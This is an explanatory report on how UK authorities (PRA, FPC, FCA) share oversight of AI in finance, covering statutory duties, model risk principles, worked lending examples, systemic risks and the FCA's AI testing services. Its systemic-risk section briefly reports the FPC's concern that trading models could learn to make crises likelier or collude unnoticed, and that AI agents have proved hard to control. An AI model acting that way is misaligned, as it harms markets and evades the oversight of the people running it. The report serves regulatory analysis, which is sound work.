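# How the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA divide responsibility for AI in UK finance

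## Who is responsible for which AI risks?

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) for work such as deciding who gets a loan, spotting fraud and answering customers. The UK has no separate regulator for AI in finance, so three existing authorities share the job. Two are part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. The third authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

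A system in which one regulator oversees firms' soundness and another oversees their conduct is usually called "twin peaks". The roles are separate because a firm can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a bank can be very safe while overcharging its customers, or go bust because it lends to everyone on generous terms.

Until 2013 a single body, the Financial Services Authority, supervised both the conduct and the soundness of financial firms. The *Financial Services Act 2012* renamed it the Financial Conduct Authority, a change that the FCA dates to 1 April 2013, and gave the supervision of banks' and insurers' soundness to the new PRA. The Act also put the FPC on a statutory footing, and those provisions came into force on the same day, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The PRA is legally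 the Bank of England, acting through the Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC).

### What each body must aim for

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the PRA's general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it authorises. It must do this mainly by trying to prevent their business from harming the stability of the UK financial system, and by limiting the damage when one of them fails. Some large banks must "ring-fence" everyday retail banking by separating it from investment banking, and there the PRA must also protect the continuity of core services. For insurers, it has an additional objective to help secure an appropriate degree of protection for policyholders. Under section 2G, the PRA has no duty to ensure that no firm ever fails, so a bank can lose money on a bad AI model, or even collapse because of one, without the PRA having breached its objectives.

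The FCA's strategic objective is to ensure that financial markets function well. The same Act sets three operational objectives under it, in the part headed *The FCA's general duties*: an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, the integrity of the UK financial system, and effective competition in consumers' interests. Parliament attached considerations to these objectives, and several are closely relevant to AI, although none mentions it. The FCA must have regard to consumers' need for timely information and advice that is "accurate and fit for purpose", which matters if a chatbot gives the advice. It may consider how easily people in deprived areas can get financial services, which matters if an algorithm scores them for credit. It must also have regard to the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their own decisions, which limits the protection it owes them.

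The FCA is also partly responsible for financial stability, because it has an objective to protect the integrity of the financial system. The legal meaning of "integrity" includes the system's soundness, stability and resilience, as well as keeping it free of financial crime and market manipulation.

The FPC's main responsibility, set out in the part of the Bank of England Act 1998 headed *Financial Policy Committee of the Bank*, is to identify, monitor and act against systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks to the stability of the whole UK financial system or a significant part of it. They include risks that come from connections between institutions and from the way risk is distributed across the sector. They can start in the UK or abroad, which is useful for overseeing AI because many of the companies that build AI models are foreign.

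In 2023 Parliament gave the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy and its growth in the medium to long term, subject to aligning with relevant international standards. The regulators must by law advance this objective so far as reasonably possible while pursuing their main objectives, and the FCA's *Secondary international competitiveness growth objective statement* says that the FCA cannot pursue growth separately from its main objectives. Either regulator could therefore choose the lighter of two rules that protect people equally well, but could not approve a dangerous use of AI simply because it would benefit the economy. The FPC already had a similar secondary aim, to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment.

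### Which firms answer to whom

Banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and a small group of designated investment firms are dual-regulated, which means the PRA supervises their soundness and the FCA supervises their conduct. Other authorised firms, including most asset managers, financial advisers and lenders that don't take deposits, are solo-regulated, which means the FCA supervises both.

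Separately from its work through the PRA, the Bank of England supervises payment systems, settlement systems and central counterparties. Central counterparties, or clearing houses, stand between the buyer and seller in a trade and take on the risk that one of them fails to pay. If a faulty AI tool disrupted a clearing house, the Bank would be the first supervisor to contact. The FCA supervises trading venues, and it co-operates with the Bank on financial market infrastructure under a separate agreement, which they must review every year. They published a joint statement on the agreement, the Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding on the supervision of Financial Market Infrastructure* (2026), on 5 June 2026.

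Responsibility for AI depends on the kind of harm, since none of the objectives above refers to a technology. The same AI system can therefore fall to one authority, two or all three. The authorities also apply rules to AI that they wrote for other purposes. In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on cyber risks from frontier AI, the most capable models. The steps they asked firms to take come under the existing framework for operational resilience, which is about keeping important services running through disruption. The FPC endorsed that approach at its June meeting, even though it judged that recent advances could pose material risks to UK financial stability.

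### An invented example: one credit model, three kinds of harm

Suppose a bank buys an AI credit model from an outside supplier and uses it to lend £500m. The model predicts that 2% of the lending will default, but 4% does. The bank loses half of each defaulted loan.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 2% | 4% |
| Loans in default | £10m | £20m |
| Loss, at half of each loan | £5m | £10m |

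The extra loss is £5m, and it is a matter for the PRA. A loss of that size could threaten a bank with little capital, but a large bank could easily absorb it. Even then, the PRA would want to know why nobody caught a default rate twice the forecast, and whether the bank relies on the same model elsewhere. Such failures are covered by the PRA's principles on model risk, which is the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or people use it wrongly.

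The model also scores some applicants too low, so the bank refuses 3,000 people who would have repaid. These refusals do not appear as a loss in the bank's accounts, and a supervisor who looked only at capital might never find them. They are a matter for the FCA, which has consumer protection and competition objectives. Its Consumer Duty is a set of rules requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

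Suppose that ten such banks use the same model, each with £500m of loans. Together they lose an extra £50m at the same time. That is small beside the UK banking system, but the pattern would interest the FPC, and no single bank's supervisor would see it by examining that bank's £5m loss. If each bank had its own model, equally likely to overestimate or underestimate losses by £5m, and the errors were independent, many would cancel out. The combined error would typically be about £16m (£5m times the square root of ten), and all ten banks would suffer an unexpected loss together only once in 1,024 cases. With a shared model, the errors don't cancel, so the combined error is always £50m, and half the time it is a loss.

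An AI supplier may not be a financial firm, but the Treasury can designate it as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

The division also depends on the type of lender. If the £500m came from a consumer credit company that takes no deposits, the FCA would be responsible for both the £5m and the 3,000 refusals.

### What happens where the duties overlap

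The PRA's problem and the FCA's problem in this example have the same cause, but fixing one can worsen the other. The bank could reduce defaults and cut its losses by raising the score an applicant needs, but it would then turn down more people who would have repaid. If the PRA pressed for the higher score, it could set back the FCA's work.

Section 3D of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* applies in such cases. It requires each regulator to consult the other before using a power in a way that may have a material adverse effect on the other's objectives. Where appropriate, each must also obtain information and advice from the other on matters of "common regulatory interest". A matter is of common regulatory interest if both regulators have similar or related functions over the same firms, if they oversee different firms but similar subject-matter, or if action by one could affect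 the other's objectives. The bank's credit model meets this definition, and the use of similar models by a bank and a solo-regulated lender probably would too.

Section 3D requires the PRA and the FCA to consult each other and exchange information, but only so far as this is compatible with each regulator's own objectives and the burden on them is proportionate to the benefit. They can do both and still disagree. The FPC is outside section 3D, but under its own legislation it must try, so far as its main objectives allow, to avoid prejudicing the PRA's and the FCA's objectives.

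Section 3E requires the two regulators to keep a published memorandum on how they will co-ordinate, review it at least once each calendar year and give the Treasury a copy to lay before Parliament. They signed the FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Bank on 26 March 2024, replacing a 2019 version. Under it, the PRA is broadly the lead regulator for dual-regulated firms, which mostly means that it handles the administration for both regulators. Each regulator assesses a firm against its own objectives, so they normally supervise separately and share their conclusions. For example, the PRA routinely tells the FCA when it has agreed to a firm's use of internal models to calculate capital requirements, and the FCA passes on findings about conduct that bear on whether a firm is prudently managed.

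For the invented bank, the two regulators would examine the same model separately and share results if someone judges them relevant. According to the memorandum, they will not share everything, because that would overwhelm each with material outside its remit. Much therefore depends on whether an FCA supervisor who finds 3,000 wrongful refusals recognises them as evidence that the bank's loss forecasts may also be wrong.

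If the regulators come into outright conflict, the PRA has the stronger hand. Section 3I, in the part of the Act headed *The Regulators*, gives it a power to direct the FCA not to take an action, or not to take it in a particular way. The FCA must be proposing to use its regulatory or insolvency powers, broadly in relation to firms that the PRA authorises. The PRA must believe that the action may have one of these effects:

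- threaten the stability of the UK financial system;
- cause a PRA-authorised firm to fail in a way that would harm that system;
- threaten the continuity of core services in the UK.

The PRA must also believe that the direction is necessary to avoid that result. The 2024 memorandum describes the core services ground as not yet in force, but section 3I now contains it without that qualification.

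Suppose the FCA proposed to make all ten banks switch off the shared model overnight, and the banks had no fallback. The PRA could direct the FCA not to do this if it thought the sudden halt might threaten stability, but not merely because it thought the order was costly or unwise. The FCA need not comply with a direction so far as it considers compliance incompatible with an international obligation of the UK, and the PRA cannot use section 3I against the FCA's powers under general competition law. The PRC makes the final decision to issue a direction, and the memorandum commits the PRA to seek a meeting with the FCA's chief executive first.

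Section 3I gives the FCA no equivalent power over the PRA, but the PRA needs the FCA's consent before it gives a new bank or insurer permission to operate.

The heads of the two regulators also sit on each other's governing bodies. The Bank's Deputy Governor for prudential regulation sits on the FCA's board, under the schedule to the 2000 Act headed *The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). The FCA's chief executive sits on the PRC, under the part of the 1998 Act headed *Prudential regulation*. Both also sit on the FPC, so each is on all three bodies and could connect the bank's £5m, the 3,000 refusals and the £50m.

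The shared seats on the FCA board and the PRC are better suited to general AI policy than to a dispute over one bank's model. Under the 2013 text of *The Financial Conduct Authority*, the Deputy Governor must stay out of FCA discussions and decisions about using its functions in relation to a particular person, which in law includes a company. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* likewise excludes the FCA's chief executive from certain PRC business. The memorandum further limits the role to areas where the two regulators' work overlaps.

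Under section 3G, the Treasury can change this division for dual-regulated firms by making an order that gives one regulator sole or main responsibility for a specified matter. As worded, the power appears wide enough to give either the PRA or the FCA responsibility for AI models in banks. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the order, though in urgent cases the Treasury could make it first and obtain approval within 28 days.

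The Financial Services and Markets Bill would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, a separate body that promotes competition and innovation in payments, and transfer its functions to the FCA. The FCA would gain new objectives and powers over payment systems, according to the law firm Linklaters in *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation*. The Bill had passed the Lords and was in the Commons on 27 November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) page. The Payment Systems Regulator keeps its powers until the Bill becomes law.

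## How does the Bank of England oversee AI, at single firms and across the system?

The PRA has no separate rulebook for AI. At banks, it relies mainly on its supervisory statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually known as SS1/23, which covers models of every kind and took effect on 17 May 2024. A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not itself a binding rule, but supervisors are likely to question a bank that falls short of one.

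The PRA defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. Both the input and the output can be qualitative, so a language model that reads loan applications and writes recommendations would probably count as one.

### What SS1/23 asks of an AI model

The hypothetical bank in the previous section bought an AI credit model that forecast a 2% default rate, but the actual rate was 4%. All five principles in SS1/23 are relevant to that bank.

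Under the first, on identification and tiering, the bank should enter the model in an inventory that records its purpose, how staff actually use it, its limitations and the range of data within which it should perform acceptably. The bank then assigns the model to a risk tier, based partly on how much is at stake, here £500m of lending, and partly on the model's complexity. For new technology, the bank may also consider how hard the model's behaviour is to predict, how hard its workings are to explain in non-technical terms, and whether its data or design could be biased. An opaque AI model will therefore tend to be in a higher tier than a simple formula that does the same job, and models in higher tiers need more rigorous and frequent checks.

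Under the second principle, on governance, the board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, including how much error, and appoints a senior manager who is accountable for the whole framework. Directors should also understand the limits of the most important models and challenge the results. The board remains responsible for models the bank buys from suppliers. The bank should check that a supplier's model meets the bank's own validation standards and that the supplier's data are relevant, and it should compare the model's forecasts with how its own loans perform. Checking a large language model against those standards may be difficult, because developers often keep their training data and methods secret.

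The third principle covers development, implementation and use. The bank should set standards for designing models, choosing them and measuring their performance, and should regularly test the data, assumptions and results. For instance, it might decide to investigate if the default rate rises above 3%. Someone would then have looked at the invented model before the rate reached 4%.

The fourth principle is independent validation. The people who check a model should have had no part in building it and no stake in its approval, and they need enough standing in the bank to report problems. AI makes their job harder because some advanced models keep changing as they take in new data. A validator's findings can then go out of date without anyone deciding to alter the model, so the bank has to keep monitoring it after approval.

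The fifth principle, on mitigants, deals with models that perform badly. The bank could add a fixed amount to every default forecast, restrict the model to small loans or stop using it. It should also have a procedure for independently reviewing adjustments to a model's output, since these can be wrong too.

All this addresses the PRA's problem with the invented model better than the FCA's. Routine monitoring would show the extra defaults, but the bank has no repayment history for the 3,000 people it wrongly refused. Checking the data for bias might reveal some of those refusals.

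The PRA also leaves much of the checking to the banks. They assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and report to their boards, but need to show the PRA the assessment only if it asks for it.

### Insurers and smaller banks

SS1/23 covers only UK banks, building societies and designated investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. It leaves out insurers, credit unions, UK branches of foreign banks, and any bank that uses the standard formulas instead. If the invented bank were in this last group, it could follow the principles, but the PRA would not expect it to.

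The exclusion of insurers from SS1/23 is awkward because insurers were early users of AI in core decisions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that in April 2025 insurers already used AI-based models widely in pricing and underwriting, while AI in banks' credit risk management was, in aggregate, still at an early stage. Insurers do have to meet more general requirements, including the PRA's expectations on outsourcing and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named people accountable for defined parts of a firm. An insurer that calculates its capital requirement with its own model also needs the PRA's approval for that model. But a pricing model can be important to an insurer without being part of its capital model, and the PRA does not appear to have published an equivalent of SS1/23 for such models.

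In January 2026, the PRA sent firms its supervisory priorities for the year. Its letter to insurers named AI as a source of innovation that brings new risks from data quality, dependence on third parties and cyber attacks, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing. The PRA also included AI in its priorities for banks. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, told MPs on 1 April that AI would therefore be a key topic of "exploration and scrutiny" in supervisors' conversations with firms. In a letter to ministers the same day, she and the PRA's chief executive, Sam Woods, wrote only of "exploration".

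### What firms told the PRA

That second letter, from Breeden and Woods (2026), also describes three roundtables that the Bank and the PRA held in late 2025 to find out what was holding firms back from adopting AI. The first group was challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, the second was global systemically important banks, and the third was insurers. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules or guidance. Many would rather supervisors shared examples of good practice, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. Most also saw no case for a PRA "sandbox", a controlled setting for trying out new technology, because they thought the FCA's testing services were enough.

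The PRA held two more sessions with chief risk officers from 21 firms, on 20 and 22 October 2025, about how to apply SS1/23 to AI (Prudential Regulation Authority, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The topics included explaining a model's output, independent validation, and overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases.

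Regulated firms have an interest in lighter rules, so their satisfaction with the framework is weak evidence that it is adequate. It is better evidence that the framework isn't stopping them from using AI, which is what the three roundtables in late 2025 were held to find out. Participants also said risk management would have to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI.

Breeden and Woods wrote that the PRA intended to build on SS1/23 during 2026, using what it had learned about good practice. The PRA amended the statement on 23 April to clarify that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition for getting permission to use an internal capital model, a change unrelated to AI (Prudential Regulation Authority, *LIAF01/26*, 2026). By early December 2026, the PRA did not appear to have published any addition on AI.

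### What the FPC can order, and what it has only requested

The FPC works largely through the PRA and the FCA and does not supervise firms itself. The Bank of England Act 1998 gives it two formal powers over these regulators. One lets it direct either regulator to apply a measure to a whole class of firms, and the regulator must comply. The FPC can use this power only for types of measure that the Treasury has specified by order, and the orders so far concern capital, leverage and mortgage lending. The FPC would probably need a new order to direct the PRA to limit banks' use of AI agents, for example.

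The FPC's other power is to make recommendations, which can cover far more subjects. It can require the PRA or the FCA to comply with a recommendation or explain why not, and it can also make recommendations to the Treasury. Its limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income is a recommendation to the PRA and the FCA, and the regulators were consulting on how to implement the latest version in April 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

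The FPC appears to have used neither power on AI. It has monitored the technology, endorsed other bodies' work and made informal requests. The closest it has come is a 2021 recommendation about reliance on outside suppliers in general, which led to the regime for critical third parties. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FPC to use its power of recommendation again if the Treasury was slow to apply that regime. Breeden replied that the FPC would continue to monitor progress.

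An informal request may be enough for now, because the heads of the PRA and the FCA sit on the FPC and have usually helped to make the requests that they would carry out. But nobody has to explain publicly if the work doesn't get done.

### Four ways AI could harm the whole system

The first concern the FPC set out in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 was greater use of AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers. A flaw in a shared model can lead many banks to make the same mistake at once, as in the example of the ten invented banks. The same can happen when banks build separate models on the same faulty open-source component. Large banks that take losses together may cut lending or lose the confidence of their creditors. The FPC compared this risk to the collective mispricing of debt before the 2008 crisis. Good risk management at each bank might not prevent it, because a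 bank can validate its own model without knowing how many others depend on the same model or component.

The second concern is AI in financial markets, where firms might take similar positions and then sell together. Borrowing makes this worse, as an invented fund can show. It has £10m of its own money and £90m of borrowed money, all in bonds, and it keeps its holdings at ten times its own money. Then bond prices fall by 2%:

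| | Before the fall | After the fall | After selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | £100m | £98m | £80m |
| Borrowing | £90m | £90m | £72m |
| Own money | £10m | £8m | £8m |

A £2m loss has forced the fund to sell £18m of bonds. If ten funds hold the same position, they sell £180m at once, and the price falls again, forcing another round of sales. This can happen without AI. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds reduced their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19bn, or 21%, and the Bank of England found that such selling had amplified market moves. AI could make this more common if funds use the same models or data and so choose the same positions.

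The FPC also raised the possibility that a profit-seeking trading model might learn that it earns more in a crisis and act in ways that make one more likely. Models might also collude without their managers intending it or noticing. On the other hand, better risk management could leave fewer funds exposed to a sudden fall, and investment products tailored to each client could make portfolios less alike. When the FPC wrote, autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. One obstacle was a shortage of good data on the unusual market conditions that matter for stability.

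The third concern is dependence on a few AI suppliers. If many banks ran customer services on the same outside model and it failed, they might all be unable to make urgent payments, and moving to another supplier could take too long. The FPC cited the worldwide IT outages of July 2024, which were caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

The last is cyber attacks. AI could help attackers find weaknesses, impersonate customers or staff, and corrupt the data firms use to train their models. If several large firms use models with the same weakness, the same method of attack could work against all of them. Firms can also use AI for defence.

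### How the FPC's view changed during 2026

At its meeting on 27 March the FPC found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that could threaten the financial system. They were not generally using it for lending, insurance underwriting or core trading decisions. One main reason was that firms thought the technology was too unpredictable and hard to interpret for the gains to be worth the risk. The FPC expected this to change, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved.

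The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) was most concerned about AI agents, which can plan and take actions with some independence. A firm that deploys one benefits, but other people may bear some of the harm, such as more payment fraud or sharper market moves. In the record published on 1 April, the FPC asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets.

Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and she thought it unrealistic to have a human approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient. The shift was more in tone than in policy, since Breeden said that more sophisticated governance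 "may be needed" and presented circuit breakers and kill switches, which would limit or halt trading across a market, as ideas to explore.

By then the most urgent problem was that frontier models could help attackers find and exploit software flaws faster than firms could repair them. Even a bank that used no AI would be a target. The FPC examined this threat at its June meeting. According to the Bank of England, the danger depends on how fast capabilities grow, how far they spread to malicious users and how quickly firms adapt. Repairs also carry risk, because rushed changes to connected systems can cause outages. SS1/23 does little to address these risks.

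The FPC met again on 25 September and concluded that AI was increasing risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also called for rigorous testing of frontier models.

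The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November describes cyber and operational risks as an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability. The FPC's technical reasons were that AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become more sophisticated. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and when they interact. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC also warned that agents at different institutions could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity (firms' access to ready cash) if they respond to similar information.

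The FPC also monitors the financing of AI companies, which could harm the financial system even if no bank used AI. A fall in their highly valued shares could spread to other markets. Their debts were modest at the start of 2026 but have grown fast. Ingham reports that in September the Bank flagged $450bn of AI-related debt issuance. By November the FPC considered the financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque".

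### MPs asked for AI stress tests

A stress test puts firms through an imaginary crisis to see whether they would cope. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee said that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing", so that firms would be ready for market shocks driven by AI. It also accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach.

Breeden rejected the accusation in her reply of 1 April. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, and described three pieces of work:

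- The Bank is analysing scenarios for how AI investment, development and adoption could affect the economy and core financial markets. It will use them to inform its wider stress testing.
- It is working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.
- It is developing simulations with other authorities to find out when AI trading agents might "herd", or all act the same way.

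She did not promise an AI-specific stress test or set a date for including an AI-driven market shock in any test. The cyber and operational tests come closest to what MPs wanted because they can show whether firms are prepared, but they cover a different kind of shock. The scenario analysis is mainly for the Bank's own understanding. It could help officials identify which AI shocks to worry about without showing whether any particular bank or fund would survive one. The Bank now runs its main test of bank capital every two years instead of every year, which leaves fewer opportunities to include AI.

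The simulation work includes Project Logos, which the Bank is running with Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The researchers place agents based on large language models in a simulated financial market and observe their behaviour. In her June speech, Breeden said the aim was to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work could also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives or halting trading when they misbehave.

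She described the work as experimental and gave no results. Even clear results might be hard to apply to today's markets. The quantitative trading firms the Bank spoke to for its April 2025 paper mostly built their own models to predict prices from historical data, and those models may not herd under the same conditions as agents built on a language model.

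## How does the FCA oversee AI, and what do its AI Lab and live testing do?

Like the PRA, the FCA has no separate rulebook for AI. It applies its existing rules on how firms treat customers, and it runs services to help firms test AI. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), firms therefore manage AI risk mainly by matching each use of AI to the rules that already cover it. When AI harms a customer, the most important rules are the Consumer Duty, which applies to the firm, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applies to the people who run it.

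### When a firm's AI harms a customer

The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. Firms must also monitor how customers fare and fix problems. The Duty applies when a firm uses AI to design products, set prices, decide who is eligible, detect fraud, handle complaints or write to customers, according to Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*.

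In a simple case, a bank's chatbot tells a customer in arrears that no help is available, when the bank has a hardship scheme. The customer lacks information they need, and the harm is foreseeable because language models are well known for giving plausible but wrong answers.

The invented bank that wrongly refused 3,000 borrowers is a harder case. The Duty does not oblige a bank to lend to anyone, and every credit model makes mistakes, so the refusals alone would probably not be a breach. The FCA would want to know whether the bank had looked for wrongful refusals. If the model gave low scores to people with irregular incomes who repay as reliably as everyone else, the bank could have found this by lending to a small sample of the people the model rejected and seeing how many repaid. If it never checked, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

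The FCA can also act against a senior manager personally. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it must show that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. A manager is therefore not automatically liable for a bad model, and one who asked for evidence that a credit model worked, and acted on warnings, would have a good defence. It is less clear what steps a manager could reasonably be expected to take when an AI agent makes thousands of decisions a day without human approval.

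The rules apply to the authorised firm that serves the customer, even when a supplier provides the AI. Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build a system or buy it. The FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs. A bank might recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, but it could not answer a customer's complaint by blaming the supplier.

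That gives firms a good reason to question their suppliers, though a small lender may have little power to make a large AI developer answer. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked for clarity on how both sets of rules apply to complex supply chains that include unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted worked examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem, according to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*.

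### What the AI Lab offers

The FCA launched its AI Lab in October 2024, according to Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026). Some parts of the Lab mainly collect and share information. The AI Input Zone is a survey, and the AI Spotlight is a collection of firms' projects. The AI Sprint was a two-day event in January 2025 where companies, academics and consumer representatives discussed how the FCA should regulate AI.

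The Lab also has two testing services, for different stages of development. The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA runs with the chip company Nvidia, is for early experiments. It gives firms more computing power, better datasets and more advanced tools than the FCA's ordinary Digital Sandbox. According to the FCA's *AI Lab* page, the first group had 23 members, from start-ups to established lenders such as Virgin Money and Shawbrook.

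AI Live Testing lets firms with systems that are nearly ready to launch try them in real markets. The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a London company that specialises in AI assurance (checking whether a system works safely and as intended). The FCA proposed the service in April 2025 and received 67 responses, which were strongly supportive, according to Freshfields (2025). Respondents thought it could reduce the regulatory uncertainty that often stalls AI projects.

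### How live testing works

To qualify for live testing, a firm must have a mature proof of concept and intend to launch soon. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, wrote in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the aim was to help firms escape "perpetual pilots".

The FCA examines the whole AI system, not just the underlying model. This includes where the firm will use the model, the controls on its inputs and outputs, how the firm evaluates it, and what the humans involved can do. Testing the model alone would reveal little about the risk to customers, because the same language model might be harmless when it summarises internal memos but dangerous when it advises people in debt.

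The work has three phases, which the FCA calls discovery, framework validation, and AI system testing. An invented debt-advice chatbot can show what they might involve:

1. In discovery, the firm explains what the chatbot does, who will use it and what could go wrong.
2. In framework validation, the firm and the FCA consider whether the firm's way of judging the chatbot is sound. Suppose the firm would accept one seriously wrong answer in 200 conversations. That sounds strict, but it would mean 5,000 wrong answers in a million conversations, so the firm might need a lower limit or a human check on the riskiest answers.
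3. In system testing, the firm tries the chatbot under controls, and the firm and the FCA evaluate the results together.

The firm can consult specialists in financial regulation and AI testing throughout. The FCA learns what firms are building and which rules they find hard to interpret.

The FCA says taking part gives firms clarity about its expectations, confidence in deployment and a chance to shape best practice, but none of these is a legal protection. Its announcements do not mention any waiver of the Consumer Duty or any promise not to take enforcement action. A firm should therefore assume that it owes the same duties to customers in a test as to any others. Taking part might still help a senior manager show that they took reasonable steps. The FCA might also later have to investigate a system it had helped to test, which could put it in an awkward position.

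The FCA has chosen two groups of firms, which it announced in FCA (2025) and FCA (2026) press releases:

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
| Uses include | Resolving debts, financial advice, handling complaints, helping customers make spending and saving decisions | Targeted support for investors, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering, checking customers' identity |

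The FCA listed the second cohort's uses but did not say which firm was testing which. Targeted support means suggestions designed for groups of customers with similar circumstances. The technology includes small language models, AI agents and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

The second cohort is due to finish testing by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. So far, there is little public evidence on whether live testing makes AI safer for customers. Even good results would come from only 14 volunteer firms (Scottish Widows took part twice), and firms that are careless with AI are probably less likely to apply.

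### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to lead the work, and he began in late 2025. He received 140 written submissions and published his report on 6 July.

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes a spectrum of autonomy on which people hand over more and more to AI. It has five human roles, which an invented saver can illustrate:

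- As an operator, she uses AI as a tool, for example to calculate the interest on an account.
- As a collaborator, she and the AI draw up a savings plan together.
- At the consultant stage, the AI compares accounts and recommends one, and she decides.
- As an approver, she authorises a transfer that the AI has prepared.
- As an observer, she sets limits and the AI moves her money whenever it finds a better rate.

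At the start of the spectrum, the main problem is whether the AI's answers are accurate. Towards the end, it becomes harder to establish what the customer consented to and who should compensate her for a mistake. The benefits may grow too. Mills reports that £300bn sits in low-interest accounts in the UK, and an extra percentage point of interest on all of it would earn savers another £3bn a year. But if enough people used such agents, money could move between banks continuously, which in theory could change how banks price their products.

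Mills concluded that the overall regulatory framework was sound. Respondents did not ask to change it but wanted to know how to apply the existing rules to AI, and no firm objected to how senior managers are held accountable. However, Mills was not a neutral judge, because he had helped build the Consumer Duty. The firms, like those at the PRA's roundtables, had an interest in lighter rules.

His seven recommendations to the FCA included:

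- reviewing the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not, within three to six months;
- clarifying how the Consumer Duty applies to more autonomous AI, and how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps;
- expanding the AI Lab, so that the FCA can evaluate AI systems itself instead of relying on the assessments of firms and suppliers;
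- developing a framework for identifying AI agents, authorising them and holding someone accountable for what they do.

He also suggested that the FCA and the PRA support better ways of managing the risks that models pose to customers. That would help with the 3,000 wrongly refused borrowers, whom the PRA's model risk principles could easily miss. He recommended a free AI service to give the public financial guidance, but the law firm A&O Shearman, in its *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), doubted that the case for spending public money on it had been made.

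The FCA's board and executives decide which of the report's recommendations to adopt. In the FCA's press release, its chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the report and said that the FCA's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules had been "critical" to keeping pace with change. He did not say there which recommendations the FCA would adopt.

The FCA responded more fully on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer (Rusu, 2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the speech confirmed that the FCA was building the recommendations into its current work. The FCA also plans to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. By early December, the FCA did not appear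 to have published the results of a perimeter review. Mills's six months end in early January 2027.

### When an AI agent needs authorisation

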